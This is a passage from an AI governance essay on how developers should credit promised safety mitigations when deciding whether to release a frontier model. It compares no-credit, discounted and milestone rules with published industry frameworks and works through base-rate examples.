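0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 25 = 32.

If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and the figure stays at 54.5. Discounted credit is therefore easiest to defend for a hosted model whose likely harms are modest. For published weights or pandemic-scale harms, the no-credit rule seems much safer, even though it will sometimes hold back a model that would have been fine. A milestone rule suits many cases in between, if someone can test the defense before it is complete.

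### What current frameworks require

The main published frameworks start from existing safeguards, but some also allow for planned ones. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, each risk report must list the mitigations "implemented as of the coverage date", which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic then assesses the remaining risk. Longer-term plans go in a separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose goals "are not hard commitments".

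Anthropic's original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon". Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that can automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

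OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) requires the risks of a model at the High level to be "sufficiently minimized" before deployment. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk before it recommends a release. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as its foundation on 28 May, when it published a separate document on how its practices fit EU and Californian law.

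In August, while rewriting the framework, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

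The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a governance body accepts the written case for its safety. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how well the safeguards work. This margin in effect discounts safeguards that already exist, so it would make little sense to credit promised ones in full.

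The most important exception concerns rivals. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. In July 2026, the EU's AI Office told companies that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidence, Uuk reported.

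Anthropic has applied something close to the no-credit rule to its own safeguards. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the programs that detect dangerous requests. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that the classifiers had not met the standard Amodei thought more capable models needed. ABC News reported that Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. A pause like this becomes a milestone rule only if outsiders know the standard in advance and can check whether the company has met it.

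### When evidence about one case should change the estimate

A base rate describes a typical promise. If a developer knows something unusual about a particular defense, ignoring it would be a mistake, but each kind of evidence bears on only part of the estimate:

| Evidence | What it should change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A passed independent test | Expected performance | Adoption and new methods of evasion |
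| Signed deployment contracts | Expected coverage | Performance, and whether customers switch the defense on |
| A binding law | The chance that a company releases a tool it can already build | Whether the tool works, and whether the deadline will move |
| A completed pilot | The chance that the defense becomes available | Performance outside the pilot and against determined attackers |

The earlier cases somewhat support the last two rows. OpenAI released its text watermark once European law required marking, but the law did not make the watermark hard to remove. YouTube's likeness detector went from a pilot to a wider launch in about ten months, but there is no public evidence of how many fakes it finds.

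Where possible, the developer should use a measured figure instead of the average from past cases. If platforms with 30 percent of the exposure have signed contracts, and no others are likely to, the developer should use 0.3 for coverage, even if past detectors averaged 0.5. News of signed contracts can therefore lower the credit when they cover less than the past average.

Other evidence changes a probability. Suppose that 40 of 100 comparable promises arrive on time. Halfway to the deadline, 24 of those 40 defenses have passed an independent test, compared with 12 of the 60 that will not arrive on time. A defense that has passed by then has a chance of

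24 / (24 + 12) = 67 percent.

A defense that has not passed a test has a 16/64, or 25 percent, chance of arriving on time, so the lack of a test result is also evidence. If a scorer raised the estimate to 67 percent after a pass but left the others at 40 percent, the estimates would average about 50 percent, when only 40 percent of the promises arrive on time.

Two pieces of evidence may also overlap. If customers signed contracts because the detector had passed its test, the contracts provide little new information about how well it works. The scorer should then use the contracts to estimate coverage, not performance.

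### How to limit special pleading

Every team can find something special about its own project, so the scorer should write down the permitted adjustments before looking at the case. These rules should state which kinds of evidence count, who must produce them, how far each can move the estimate, and the limit on the total change. For example, an independent test might raise a 40 percent chance of arrival to at most 67 percent, while an enthusiastic demonstration by the company would change nothing.

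The list needs bad signs as well as good ones, because otherwise the estimate can only go up. Bad signs could include a missed interim date, a failed test, the departure of the project's leaders or six months without an update. Ideally, someone outside the release team would apply the list, and the developer would publish both the base rate and the adjusted figure.

Over time, the scorer can check whether the adjustments helped by squaring the gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting arrival as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose an adjustment raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8. If the defense arrives, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.04, but if it doesn't, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.64. On average, the adjustment improves the forecasts only if more than 60 percent of such defenses arrive. If adjusted forecasts keep doing worse than the plain base rate, the scorer should stop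 adjusting.

An unusual case may depend on a kind of evidence that isn't on the list. The developer could argue for an exception, but it should apply the fixed rules to the current release and add the new kind of evidence to the list for later releases. This will occasionally be unfair to a good defense, but otherwise people would decide what counts as good evidence when they already know which answer they want.

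### What the rules encourage companies to do

As with transport budgets, a fixed discount may encourage inflated promises. If the developer credits half of any promised reduction in harm, a company that expects a 40 percent reduction can promise 80 percent and get credit for the full 40. The discount can also discourage investment. A company that spends more to make its detector reliable gets the same credit as a careless one, and once the model is released, the developer has less reason to help finish the defense.

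The no-credit rule gives a developer a strong reason to build its own safeguards, because it cannot release the model without them. According to Johnson, Amodei similarly favors pausing training over limiting computing power because pauses create incentives to build safer technology. The rule works less well when other organizations control the defense. A platform that competes with the developer could delay installing a detector and so delay the release. A milestone rule has the same weakness if one company can block a milestone, so it is better to require that the defense cover a certain share of the exposure than to require particular platforms to cooperate.

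One way to address the problem of the fixed discount is to score each company's record. Partial pooling, which combines a small class with a larger one, works for companies too. Suppose the on-time rate for all companies is 40 percent and counts as much as 8 cases. A company that kept 5 of its 6 earlier promises gets an estimate of (5 + 3.2)/14, or 59 percent, while one that kept 1 of 6 gets 30 percent. A similar score for promised performance would correct for exaggeration, since a company that promises 80 and delivers 40 would have its next promise cut in half. New companies would start at the general rate, so they could still exaggerate once.

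Anthropic's roadmap shows what such a record might contain. In February 2026 the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building a new way to test its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also moved the deadline for the first phase of its long-term security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026 because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. That may have been the right decision, but a scorer should still record that Anthropic missed the original date.

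Anthropic sets these goals, judges most of the results itself, and controls nearly all of the work. The record is therefore better evidence about its internal safeguards than about a defense that thousands of maintainers or platforms would have to install. A company could also improve its score by promising many easy things, so the scorer should compare only promises of similar difficulty.

The other reply is to reopen the release decision if the defense doesn't arrive by the promised date. Commey recommends that the memorandum behind each release define in advance what would trigger a review, including failure to deploy promised mitigations, publication of new foreign weights, or a large fall in the cost of running models. Commey also wants the milestones of a defender-first window to track protection, such as tested patches and protected systems. This matters because reported flaws can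 increase much faster than repairs, as Project Glasswing showed.

A review is useful only if it can change something, so the developer should decide beforehand what happens if the date passes without the defense. For instance, the riskiest features could switch off until it arrives. The developer should tell customers this in advance so that they don't build a business on those features. Without such a default, the easiest outcome of every review is another extension. If people have already downloaded the weights, even a strict review can affect only the next release.
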